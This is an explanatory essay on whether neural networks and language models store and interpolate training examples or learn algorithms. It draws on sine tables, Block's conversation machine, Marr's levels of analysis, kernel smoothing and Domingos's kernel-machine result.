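# Lookup Tables or Algorithms: Do Neural Networks Learn the Process Behind Their Training Data?

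## Three ways to produce the same numbers

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training automatically adjusts the numbers inside the program, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, train mostly on text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about what this training produces inside them. The models may store pieces of text and blend them, carry out something like the thinking that produced the text, or calculate their answers by methods that none of the writers used.

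The same possibilities exist in a much smaller problem, finding the sine of 35 degrees. In a right triangle, the sine of an angle is the length of the opposite side divided by the length of the hypotenuse, the longest side.

One way to find it is to look it up. A lookup table is a stored list of inputs with their outputs, which a user consults instead of calculating. Suppose the table gives the sine of every tenth degree from 0 to 90. It has no entry for 35, but it has 0.5000 for 30 degrees and 0.6428 for 40, and since 35 lies halfway between them a sensible guess is the average, 0.5714. The true value is 0.5736. Estimating an output by blending the stored outputs of nearby inputs is interpolation, and for this straight-line kind there is a guarantee: the error is never more than

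h²/8 × M

where h is the gap between entries and M is the largest size that the function's second derivative (a measure of how sharply the curve bends) reaches within the gap. With angles in radians, as the formula requires, h is 0.1745. The second derivative of the sine is minus the sine, so M is 0.6428 and the bound comes to 0.0024. The actual error is 0.0022. Halving the gap cuts the bound to about a quarter, so a table with enough entries can be as accurate as anyone likes, provided the question falls between two of them.

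One can also find the sine by drawing a right triangle with an angle of 35 degrees and a hypotenuse of 100 mm, then measuring the opposite side with a ruler. That side is a little over 57 mm long, so the sine is about 0.57. The accuracy depends on the drawing, and an error of half a degree in the angle changes the answer by about 0.007.

The last method needs neither a table nor a triangle. Convert the angle to radians, which gives x = 0.6109, and work out

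x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 = 0.6109 − 0.0380 + 0.0007 = 0.5736

with an error below 0.00001. This is an algorithm, a fixed procedure that works out the output from the input, including inputs that nobody has tried before.

At 35 degrees the answers differ by less than 0.004, which is too little to matter for most purposes, but at 180 degrees the choice of method matters a good deal. The table stops at 90 degrees. Extending the line through its last two entries, 0.9848 and 1.0000, gives about 1.14 at 180 degrees, where the true value is 0. (No sine is larger than 1.) The ruler method still works if the hypotenuse becomes a 100 mm arm turning about one end, with the sine read from the height of its tip. At 180 degrees the arm lies flat, so the height is 0. The three terms of the series give 0.52, but anyone who knows the rule behind the terms can add more, and six terms come within 0.001 of the right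 answer. Someone using the table can't extend it this way and needs new entries from another source.

### The process behind the table

If somebody made the table by measuring triangles, only measuring with a ruler repeats that process. The series computes the same function more accurately, but by a different process. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a method matches the process behind the data.

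The answer also depends on how the table was made, and most real tables were made in other ways. *Calculating Machines and numerical tables* (de Mol and Durand-Richard, 2016) describes how the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the making of new trigonometric and logarithmic tables like a factory. Four or five mathematicians did the analysis. Seven or eight calculators turned the formulas into starting values for each sheet. Seventy or eighty workers then filled in the remaining ninety-nine lines, using the method of differences, which required them only to add and subtract. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9. The gaps grow by 2 each time, so the next gap is 11 and the next square is 36, which can be found without multiplying. Charles Babbage designed his difference engine to do the work of this last group. If a table of sines was made this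 way, measuring with a ruler is the method that doesn't match how its numbers were produced.

The generating process is whatever produced the data, such as people adding on paper, a person thinking and writing, the rules of a game, or a physical law. Someone who has only the printed numbers may be unable to tell which process produced them, unless the mistakes reveal it.

The methods also overlap. Even the crude estimate of 0.5714 from the table took an addition and a division. A more careful user takes the table's entries for 20, 30, 40 and 50 degrees, adds the middle two and multiplies by 9, then subtracts the outer two and divides by 16. The result is 0.5736, correct to four places. The series, in turn, relies on stored numbers such as 6 and 120. De Mol and Durand-Richard argue that modern computers, which handle data and programs in the same way, have made tables and algorithms increasingly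 interchangeable. A network could easily combine the two, with a coarse store of examples and a clever rule for using it.

### What training asks of a language model

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the units that come after it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes the solutions that networks find as billions of weighted connections between units, which helps explain why these solutions are so hard to interpret.

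A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer, using the tokens before it. The numbers for "bat" may at first represent features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

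Training uses the same probabilities. The text already contains the next token, so the procedure can check how much probability the model assigned to it. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is that probability. The penalty is about 1.39 when p is 0.25, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 0 when p is 1. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Keller and Eisenmann describe later stages that train the model on examples of following instructions, on people's ratings of answers, and on working through problems in intermediate steps before replying. After these stages a model no longer just imitates what somebody wrote, so "the process behind the data" is less clearly defined for a finished chat assistant than for a model that has only predicted text.

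The penalty depends only on the model's outputs. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities get the same penalty, even if one uses something like a table and the other reasons through the sentence. So training does not directly reward a network for copying the writer's procedure. It may do so indirectly if that procedure is the most compact or the easiest for training to reach, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is.

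Many people suspect that networks rely on surface statistics, meaning regularities in which symbols occur together, described without reference to what caused them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), a study of a network trained on the moves of a board game, contrasts a long list of such correlations with an internal representation of the process that generates the sequences. The contrast is useful, but surface statistics are not necessarily weak, and some amount to an algorithm of their own. In the ten-degree table of sines, every entry equals 1.9696 times the one before it, minus the one before that. For example, 1.9696 × 0.5000 − 0.3420 gives 0.6428, the entry for 40 degrees. This pattern concerns only the printed numbers, yet a person who noticed it could extend the table from 90 degrees to 180 and finish within 0.001 of the true value without knowing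 any trigonometry. The pattern holds because the multiplier is twice the cosine of 10 degrees, but a person could find that number by trial.

### A machine that converses from a table

For any device with a finite number of possible inputs, a table listing each input with the device's output could in principle give all the same answers. This includes language models, since they have a fixed vocabulary and read a limited length of text. If the output is a set of probabilities, the table stores those. Two systems are equivalent in behaviour when they give the same output for every input in some agreed range. Since a table can match the device in this way, equivalence in behaviour does not establish anything about the procedure that produces it.

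In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block turned this into a thought experiment about conversation. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences within an hour. Block imagines a very large team picking out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and recording them on tape. The team might choose sensible replies by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a questioner types a sentence, a machine searches the tape for strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the questioner types again, the machine searches for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the questioner might say.

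This machine could sustain any one-hour conversation. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. But he doesn't require intelligent things to work as people do. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles just like humans but whose minds use quite different machinery, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His view therefore allows for a network that computes its answers by its own method instead of looking them up.

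Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies to Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea to a 1956 remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy and objects to Block's picture of the table as the work of a team of writers. If cognitive science produced a working computational model of a mind, automatic program transformations could convert it into a table, much as a compiler replaces 7 × 8 with 56 before a program runs. McDermott argues that one should then be willing to grant the table whatever mental states the model had. He also points out that the table would have to store timings, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge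 could catch a machine that did not pause. Whether two systems are equivalent therefore depends partly on how much one counts as behaviour.

McDermott has a point about intelligence, and it may well be impossible to settle that question by examining the table. The question of procedure is easier to settle. A table of sines calculated from the series is in a sense the series run in advance, but it stops at 90 degrees, and the series also works for larger angles. McDermott acknowledges a similar limit when he says that the converted program would have the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan.

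Block's machine is too large to describe any real network. He imagines an objector who supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Block answers that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. That is a good reply in philosophy, but it doesn't help anyone build one. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token prompts, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and even a trillion weights could not hold a separate answer for each prompt. Nearly all prompts of any real length are also new, so most of the answers were never in the training text. The table view of language models therefore has to be that they interpolate from that text. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View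 of MAMLMs*, takes a model to be averaging the continuations of word-sequences close to the prompt, a form of what statisticians call kernel smoothing.

### Levels of description

Another machine in Block's paper complicates the phrase "generating process". It starts from the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a person's body and computes how they all move, so it would type whatever that person would have typed. It follows the physical process behind the text far more closely than any table does. Still, Block thinks that when the person does philosophy, the machine is only computing the paths of particles. He then suggests variants that simulate the person's neurons or psychology. Each of these repeats the process behind the text, but they have very little in common.

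The usual way to make these distinctions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr held that we must understand any information-processing device at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, so the register adds. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes, for instance adding decimal digits from the right and carrying whenever a column exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, but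 the physical implementation is very different.

Ku and colleagues and Keller and Eisenmann both apply Marr's levels to language models, roughly as follows.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why? | Sums, because that is how prices combine | Probabilities for the next token, because training scores them |
| Algorithmic | With what representations, and by what steps? | Decimal digits, right to left, with carrying | In dispute |
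| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or transistors | Units and weights, run as matrix multiplications on computer chips |

Language models are unusual because engineers understand the top and bottom rows well, having built them, but understand the middle row poorly. Engineers can print out every weight and every multiplication, but that doesn't explain the middle row, just as a casual reader couldn't tell from the cash register's wiring diagram that the machine carries digits when it adds.

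Marr thought that outside observation could still reveal something about the middle level, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Ku and colleagues report a case in which researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Any procedure that counts letters one by one should be about as accurate for 29 as for 30. The likely reason for the gap is that 30 appears more often in ordinary text, which suggests a process that depends on how common the answer is. The result covers one task and one model, and it is much stronger evidence of what GPT-4 was not doing than of what it was doing.

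### What it would mean to match the process

A match at this middle level is called homologous, a term from biology. Biologists call two structures homologous when they descend from the same structure in a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same forearm bones because both animals inherited them. An insect's wing and a bird's wing are called analogous because they do the same job but evolved separately.

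Networks have no ancestors in this sense. A writer causally influences a language model only through text, and the model does not inherit the mechanism that produced the text. "Homologous" therefore needs a looser meaning for networks. A homologous mechanism is one that matches the generating process in its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. For example, a child who adds 47 and 38 by the usual method adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1 and gets 85. A cash register follows the same steps with gears or transistors, so its mechanism is homologous to the child's. A shopkeeper who calculates 47 plus 40, less 2, also gets 85, but without carrying. Someone with an exceptional memory might know all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers by heart and do no arithmetic.

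We can't tell these methods apart by their answers, but we could by interfering with their steps. If the child forgets the carry, the answer comes out as 75. If we block the carry inside the register, it also shows 75. The shopkeeper's method has no step we could block to get this effect. Causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a network implements a given algorithm, builds on comparisons of this kind.

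*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) asks whether the likeness between brains and artificial networks is analogy rather than homology. Their implementations clearly differ. An artificial neuron is a short mathematical function, while a single pyramidal cell in the cortex has separate compartments for signals arriving by different routes. Brains and networks could still use the same algorithm, as the child and the register do.

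The network's method and the child's could also match in part. Bird wings and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but only analogous as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. Similarly, a network that adds might keep track of a carried digit, as the child does, but compute and use it in ways the child never would.

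## The view that networks interpolate between stored examples

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, DeLong describes a language model as a very flexible function from strings of words to the words that come next. When a prompt appears in the training text, the function's obvious value is the continuation found there. But such prompts are rare. DeLong estimates that a twenty-word string that is not a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate has less than a 0.1% chance of ever having been written before. When a prompt is not in the training text, the model has to interpolate, and he thinks the secret of these models lies in how they do this and in the shape of the training data.

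DeLong wrote this in April 2025 in reply to Scott Cunningham, an economist who had been impressed by new research on Anthropic's model Claude. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began. Cunningham called this planning. DeLong agreed that the research had revealed interesting things about how the model works, but he wanted to know why it behaves as it does, and thought that comparing it to a brain made this harder to understand. For his own example, he gave ChatGPT the citation for an edition of Machiavelli's *The Prince* and asked for the address of the scanned copy on archive.org. It returned the wrong address. Blending would produce this kind of mistake because a web address that resembles several real ones usually leads nowhere, even though an average of several good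 sentences may be a good sentence.

### Parrots and blurry pictures

The idea is older than DeLong's version. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote mainly about the problems with ever larger models, such as the energy used in training and the biases in text from the internet. To explain why fluent output misleads people, they described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has observed, based on how likely words are to combine and without reference to meaning. They called it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

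Only part of this critique is about mechanism. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text has no grounding in an intention to communicate, in a model of the reader's state of mind, or in "any model of the world". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the passage sentence by sentence and takes its main point to be that these systems write fluently without informed intention or accountability. A network could fit that description and still run a correct algorithm for addition. The claim about a model of the world is easier to refute, because someone could look inside a network and find one. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the critique is wrong on some readings and still valid on others, and that it persists because nobody defined it clearly.

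Bender still holds that language models manipulate only the form of language and that readers imagine a mind behind the text where there is none. She said so in two interviews with Spanish newspapers, El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) and, in November, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). Her co-author Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, explains that the phrase was meant to name the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. Neither point settles what a network does between input and output. DeLong (2025), in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, complains that the panel launching the book Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna agreed on what AI was not but had very little to say about what it is.

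The science fiction writer Ted Chiang came closer to proposing a mechanism in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a 2023 essay for The New Yorker. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a photograph's detail, and the software that displays it fills in an approximation. Chiang suggested that a language model compresses the text of the web in a similar way. In his account, the model no longer has the exact words, so it has to paraphrase, which looks like understanding, and it fills in missing facts with something plausible. *The Great A.I. Hallucination*, a New Republic podcast episode whose guests include Chiang and Bender, opens with an example that fits this account. A law professor asked ChatGPT for a list of lawyers who had sexually harassed someone, and it falsely named a prominent lawyer, citing a Washington Post story that did not exist.

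Chiang also described a case where his analogy would fail. The best way to compress a file containing a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those, so a model that compressed its training text well enough would no longer be much like a blurry picture.

### How kernel smoothing works

DeLong's version borrows a formula from statistics. Kernel smoothing estimates the output for a new input x as a weighted average of stored outputs:

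f(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is a stored input and yᵢ is its output. The kernel K is large when two inputs are similar and near zero when they are not. Dividing by the sum of the K values makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the only relevant sentences in the training text are "It was sunny, so she took her hat" and "It was raining, so he took his umbrella", and the prompt is "It was raining, so she took her". A simple kernel gives each sentence a weight of K = exp(−d²/2), where d is the number of words, not counting the last, that differ from the prompt. The sunny sentence differs in one word and gets a weight of 0.607. The rainy sentence differs in two and gets 0.135. The smoother therefore gives "hat" a probability of 0.607/0.742, or 0.82, and "umbrella" a probability of 0.18.

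Most people would choose "umbrella", and the smoother would too if its kernel assigned a larger distance to a change in the weather than to a change in the pronouns. If we count the change from "raining" to "sunny" as a distance of 2, and the change from "she" and "her" to "he" and "his" as a distance of 1, the two weights swap and "umbrella" gets 0.82. The stored sentences stay the same, so the whole improvement comes from the measure of similarity.

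The width of the kernel also matters. If we double every distance, the nearest sentence gets 99.8% of the weight and the smoother nearly copies it, so a lookup table is one extreme of the same formula. If we shrink every distance towards zero, the smoother averages everything in the store, whatever the prompt.

Today's language models are transformers, networks whose layers each have two main parts. One part, attention, uses this formula almost exactly to carry information between tokens. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token it can draw on. It then averages the values, with weights that grow exponentially as query and key become more alike. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recognised this as kernel smoothing, and DeLong's *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT* discusses Shalizi's puzzlement that it works so well.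 Markov models, which predict the next word from a limited number of preceding words, are very old, and Shalizi concedes that nobody had used them to get results anywhere close to these. He still favours a description of this general kind, and in his 2026 workshop talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he treats generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis.

Attention, however, smooths across the tokens in the prompt. DeLong's claim is about the training text, which the model no longer has when it answers. Connecting the model's answers to its training examples requires a different argument.

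### Writing a network as a sum over its training examples

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos supplied one. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that deep networks are roughly equivalent to a method that memorises the data and predicts from similarity. A kernel machine has the form

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

It resembles a smoother, except that the coefficients aᵢ can be negative and need not add up to 1.

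The proof follows the output for one new input x while training changes the weights. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each weight in proportion to how much the move would reduce the penalty. The penalty depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the training examples. So each example pushes on each weight with a force that is the product of two things: how badly the network is doing on that example, and how sensitive its output there is to that weight. When the weights move, the output for x moves too, according to its own sensitivity to each of them. Multiplying these and adding over all the weights gives

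rate of change of f(x) = −Σ eᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

where eᵢ is the slope of the penalty for example i (for a squared error, simply the output minus the target) and

Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σ (sensitivity of f(x) to weight j) × (sensitivity of f(xᵢ) to weight j)

with the sum running over all weights j at time t. This is the similarity measure. It is large when the changes that raise the output for xᵢ also raise the output for x. Adding up these pushes over the whole of training, and starting from the output that the untrained network gave, yields the finished network's answer.

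The mathematical result holds under broader conditions than Domingos assumed. His version required infinitely small training steps. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, extended it to networks with more than one output and to steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* gives an exact version for networks that sort inputs into classes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) points out that the result still holds if the learning rate, which sets how fast the weights move, changes during training.

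It is less clear what the result implies. Take the smallest possible network, f(x) = wx, with one weight that starts at 0, and train it on a single example, x = 2 with output 6. Training ends at w = 3. The sensitivity of the output to w is x, so the kernel is K(x, 2) = 2x, and working through the formula gives a coefficient of 1.5. The network is therefore exactly a kernel machine, f(x) = 1.5 × 2x. For an input of 100 it gives 300. A kernel smoother with the same single example in store would give 6 for 100, and for every other number. Both are kernel methods in Domingos's sense or the statistician's, but one of them multiplies by 3. (Whether 3 was the right number to learn from one example is another matter.)

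There is also a technical objection, which Domingos concedes in a remark. He puts his result into the standard form by dividing each example's accumulated push by its accumulated similarity to x, which leaves coefficients and a constant b that depend on x. In an ordinary kernel machine, these are fixed once training ends. If they can change with every query, any function f can be written in this form, including one computed by a program that calculates sines from a series. It takes only one stored example x₁, with a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁) wherever K is not zero.

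Courtois and colleagues find this dependence on x difficult to interpret and suggest stopping one step earlier, before the division. The errors eᵢ then no longer depend on x, but the kernel changes throughout training because the sensitivities depend on the weights. This means the network learns the similarity measure itself. In the note *gradient descent and kernel machines*, jrmlhermitte argues that gradient descent gives a true kernel machine only if training starts near the solution, where the sensitivities hardly change.

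In the umbrella example, a person chose to make the weather matter more than the pronouns. A network has to learn which features matter, and Domingos's formula allows the similarity measure to be as complicated as the network itself. The formula is best read as an account of how training produced the weights. When the network runs, it uses those weights and does not compare the prompt with stored examples.

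Courtois and colleagues also tested how far the formula helps in practice. Their networks solved simple, low-dimensional tasks perfectly, and the kernel helped explain how. They then trained a network on a harder task, recovering a filled shape from its outline. It failed on shapes too different from those in the training set, as Domingos would expect. This supports the interpolation view, but only for small networks working on pictures. A larger network trained on other data might not fail in the same way.

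### Tables inside the network

Better support comes from looking at the other main part of a transformer's layers, the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a paper from 2020, points out that one can write its output as

FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the list of numbers for the current token, kᵢ and vᵢ are lists of weights that training has fixed, and f is a simple function that turns most mismatches into zero or nearly so. Apart from the missing division, this is the smoothing formula again, with the keys kᵢ as stored inputs and the values vᵢ as stored outputs. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each key matches a pattern in the text so far and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. One key might respond to text about the location of the Eiffel Tower,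 for example, with a value that favours "Paris".

Later work found this a useful way to interpret a network. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these built-in memories with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into readable parts. It finds little difference in how interpretable they are.

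The keys are not training examples, however. Pythia 2.8B, an open language model that researchers often study, has roughly 330,000 of them and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so there is one key for nearly a million tokens. Training examples do leave a trace, which *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) makes explicit for any linear layer, meaning a layer that only multiplies its input by a grid of weights. Each training step adds to the grid the product of an error signal eₜ and the input xₜ that the layer received at that step. After training, the layer's output for a new input x is

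W₀x + Σ (xₜ · x) eₜ

where W₀ is the grid before training. So the layer behaves exactly as if it compared x with every input it ever received and added up the matching error signals. But the grid stores only the total. A grid of a thousand by a thousand has a million numbers in it whether it has seen ten examples or ten billion, and no one can in general separate them again. And the xₜ are the outputs of earlier layers, which may already have done a good deal of calculating.

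The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found the clearest case of a lookup table while seeking a better explanation of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. By disabling parts of the model, the team traced the recall of 1,500 athletes' sports to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 units. Given the tokens of a name, these layers reliably produced the sport, but the team could not explain how they did so in terms of meaningful intermediate steps.

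The team then argued that they should have expected this. In a task of pure memorisation, knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the others. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for is little help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The input has some general features, such as the athlete's first name being George, but only features specific to one person determine the answer. So a neuron in the middle of the network can only be described by listing its value for each athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Each neuron is then a small table, and the network adds up the tables so that the right sport scores highest.

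How much this supports the interpolation view depends on the task. The team acknowledges that one can describe any neuron this way if the list of possible inputs is finite. A neuron that detects vertical edges in photographs also has a table of its outputs, but there is a shorter and more useful description of it. The team found no shorter description for the athletes, but it had picked that task because there was probably no rule to find. The result shows that a network can hold a large table when there is no simpler rule to learn, but not that it uses one for problems that do have a rule.

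Many tasks combine rules with memorisation. To form English plurals, a network could add "s" and memorise exceptions such as "children". Even recalling athletes' sports was not entirely memorisation, since the last token of a name was enough to guess the sport better than chance. The team also found that whenever it refuted a hypothesis about the recall mechanism, several similar ones remained, often harder to test, so it may have missed some hidden structure.

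### How large a table would have to be

If a network were a complete table, we could tell from its size. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how small such a table can be when its entries are compressed as much as possible.

Let the table have N entries in total, counting inputs and outputs separately. Suppose a particular entry i appears nᵢ times and takes ℓᵢ bits, so that the table's length is L = Σ nᵢℓᵢ. The entries can't all be short, because a program must be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality expresses this limit as

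Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) ≤ 1

with the sum running over the different entries. The shortest table uses the whole allowance, so the sum equals 1. Minimising L under that condition, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives nᵢ = λ ln 2 × 2^(−ℓᵢ) for every i. Adding these equations together gives N = λ ln 2. Dividing one by the other, 2^(−ℓᵢ) = nᵢ/N, so ℓᵢ = log₂(N/nᵢ) and the smallest possible table has length

L = Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ)

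For example, a table that maps two inputs to "yes" and two others to "no" has 8 entries, counting both inputs and outputs. Each input appears once and takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. "Yes" and "no" each appear twice, and each occurrence takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The total is 4 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 20 bits. If all four outputs were different, the total would be 24 bits, so more varied outputs take more space. The formula leaves out the space needed for the program that searches the table.

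We can apply the bound to the version of Google's Gemma 4 that DeLong (2026) runs on his own computer in *On-Device Local-Model "LLM Coherence"*. It has 31 billion weights and takes up 18 GB, about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. By the formula, a table of that size has room for fewer than five billion different prompts, however short the answers. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Most of those are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, the table would hold only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones.

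This bound rules out only a complete table. It doesn't rule out a kernel smoother, which stores a limited number of examples and blends them by a rule to produce some answer to every prompt. The bound has no bearing on how good those answers are.

In the discussion below the post, readers questioned its author about programs that mix algorithm and lookup. One example was a function that squares the last digit of a whole number. A program could calculate the digit and then look up its square in a table of ten entries. The author counts this as computing the function because the program has a fixed length, works for every whole number, and captures something important about the function by taking the last digit. A reader replied that almost all real programs mix algorithm and lookup, and that it matters more which algorithm a program contains when predicting what it will do.

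The same thing can happen inside a kernel. A smoother for addition might treat 47 + 38 as nearly identical to 46 + 39 and 45 + 40, and quite unlike 47 + 39. With a few hundred stored sums, it would add two-digit numbers correctly. But to match 47 + 38 with 46 + 39, the kernel must somehow detect that the sums are equal, which takes most of the computation needed to add them. Such a smoother would be both interpolating and adding.

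### Why new inputs rarely lie between old ones

In the sine table, 35 degrees lay between 30 and 40, which guaranteed a small error. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new inputs to a network almost never lie between the stored examples. They used a natural definition of "between" for inputs that are lists of many numbers: a new point lies between the stored points if it is a weighted average of them, with no negative weights and weights that add up to 1. On a flat sheet of paper, such points fill the area inside a rubber band stretched around the stored ones.

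A simple case shows why this becomes rare. Suppose every input is a list of 100 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then lies at a distance of about √100 = 10 from the centre. An average of stored inputs can't lie further in any direction than the furthest of them, so for a new input at distance 10 to be such an average, at least one stored input must reach 10 or beyond in the new input's direction. Measured along any one direction, the stored inputs follow the same bell curve, so each has a chance of about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ of reaching that far. Even among a trillion stored inputs, the chance that one of them does so is below one in a hundred billion, so the new input is almost certainly outside the rubber band. Balestriero and his colleagues reported similar results for real images and for trained networks' representations of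 them.

A kernel smoother still works when an input lies outside the stored examples, but it loses the guarantee. Its formula needs only similarities, and we applied it in the umbrella example without checking whether the prompt lay between the two stored sentences. Distance also becomes less informative. In the same 100-dimensional case, two random inputs are typically about 14 apart, and 95% of pairs are between 12 and 16 apart. Because random inputs are almost all far apart, and by similar distances, a smoother that used plain distance would have little basis for weighting one stored example above another.

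DeLong could answer that text, unlike random numbers, follows grammar and returns to the same subjects. Perhaps only a few features of a prompt matter for what comes next, so prompts that share those features really are close. That seems right, and it is probably the best reply available. But it again depends on the similarity measure, since the network has to learn which features matter.

### Whether "only interpolation" rules anything out

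In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner object to critics who often argue that a language model cannot reason or understand because it only performs statistical calculations or only predicts the next token. They call this the redescription fallacy. The same reasoning would show that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings. The description may be true, but the critic still has to show that a system that fits it can't reason or understand.

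*A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* defends the usefulness of plain descriptions with the example of programs that learned to play Atari games. An older method, Q-learning, used a table with a row for each state of the game and a column for each possible action to record how well each action tended to turn out. In Pong, the paddles and ball can be in so many positions, and the ball can move at so many speeds, that a program hardly ever sees the same state twice, so the table is useless. Researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar values to similar states. Someone who knows this understands the achievement better than someone who has only heard that a digital brain taught itself to play. But the post admits that functions are very general, and that a function approximator could in principle contain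 an agent.

A commenter on the post argues that such descriptions fail to predict what networks can learn, citing two problems. In the first, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones at a few fixed positions is odd or even. This rule is simple, but it is extremely hard for networks to learn when the data contains a little noise. The second problem is predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Scientists looked for regularities for decades with little success, but networks learned to predict the shapes.

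The interpolation view explains the failure rather well. Changing a single digit at one of the chosen positions reverses the answer, so a string's nearest neighbours are often misleading. The view offers no comparable explanation of the success. After the fact, one can say that sequences that are similar by some suitable measure must fold into similar shapes, but no one could have used this to predict that a network would find that measure.

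DeLong's version has the merit of making predictions. In his second note of April 2025, he argued that more data and computing power would make the interpolation finer, but that the process would probably run into limits. He took the muted reception of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 as a sign that it had. His explanation for later stages of training was that a model trained on the internet has absorbed a lot of rubbish with some areas of good material in it, and that reinforcement learning and clever prompting both work by moving the prompt into one of those areas.

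The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) rejects this kind of continuity. It argues that the parrot label described models that had only learned to predict internet text, and that today's models are nothing like them. Domingos's derivation partly supports DeLong here, because it covers gradient descent of any kind. If a model improves by attempting problems and receiving rewards, its own attempts join the sum as examples. But the stored examples then include material that no person wrote, which makes it hard to maintain that the model is summarising what people typically say.

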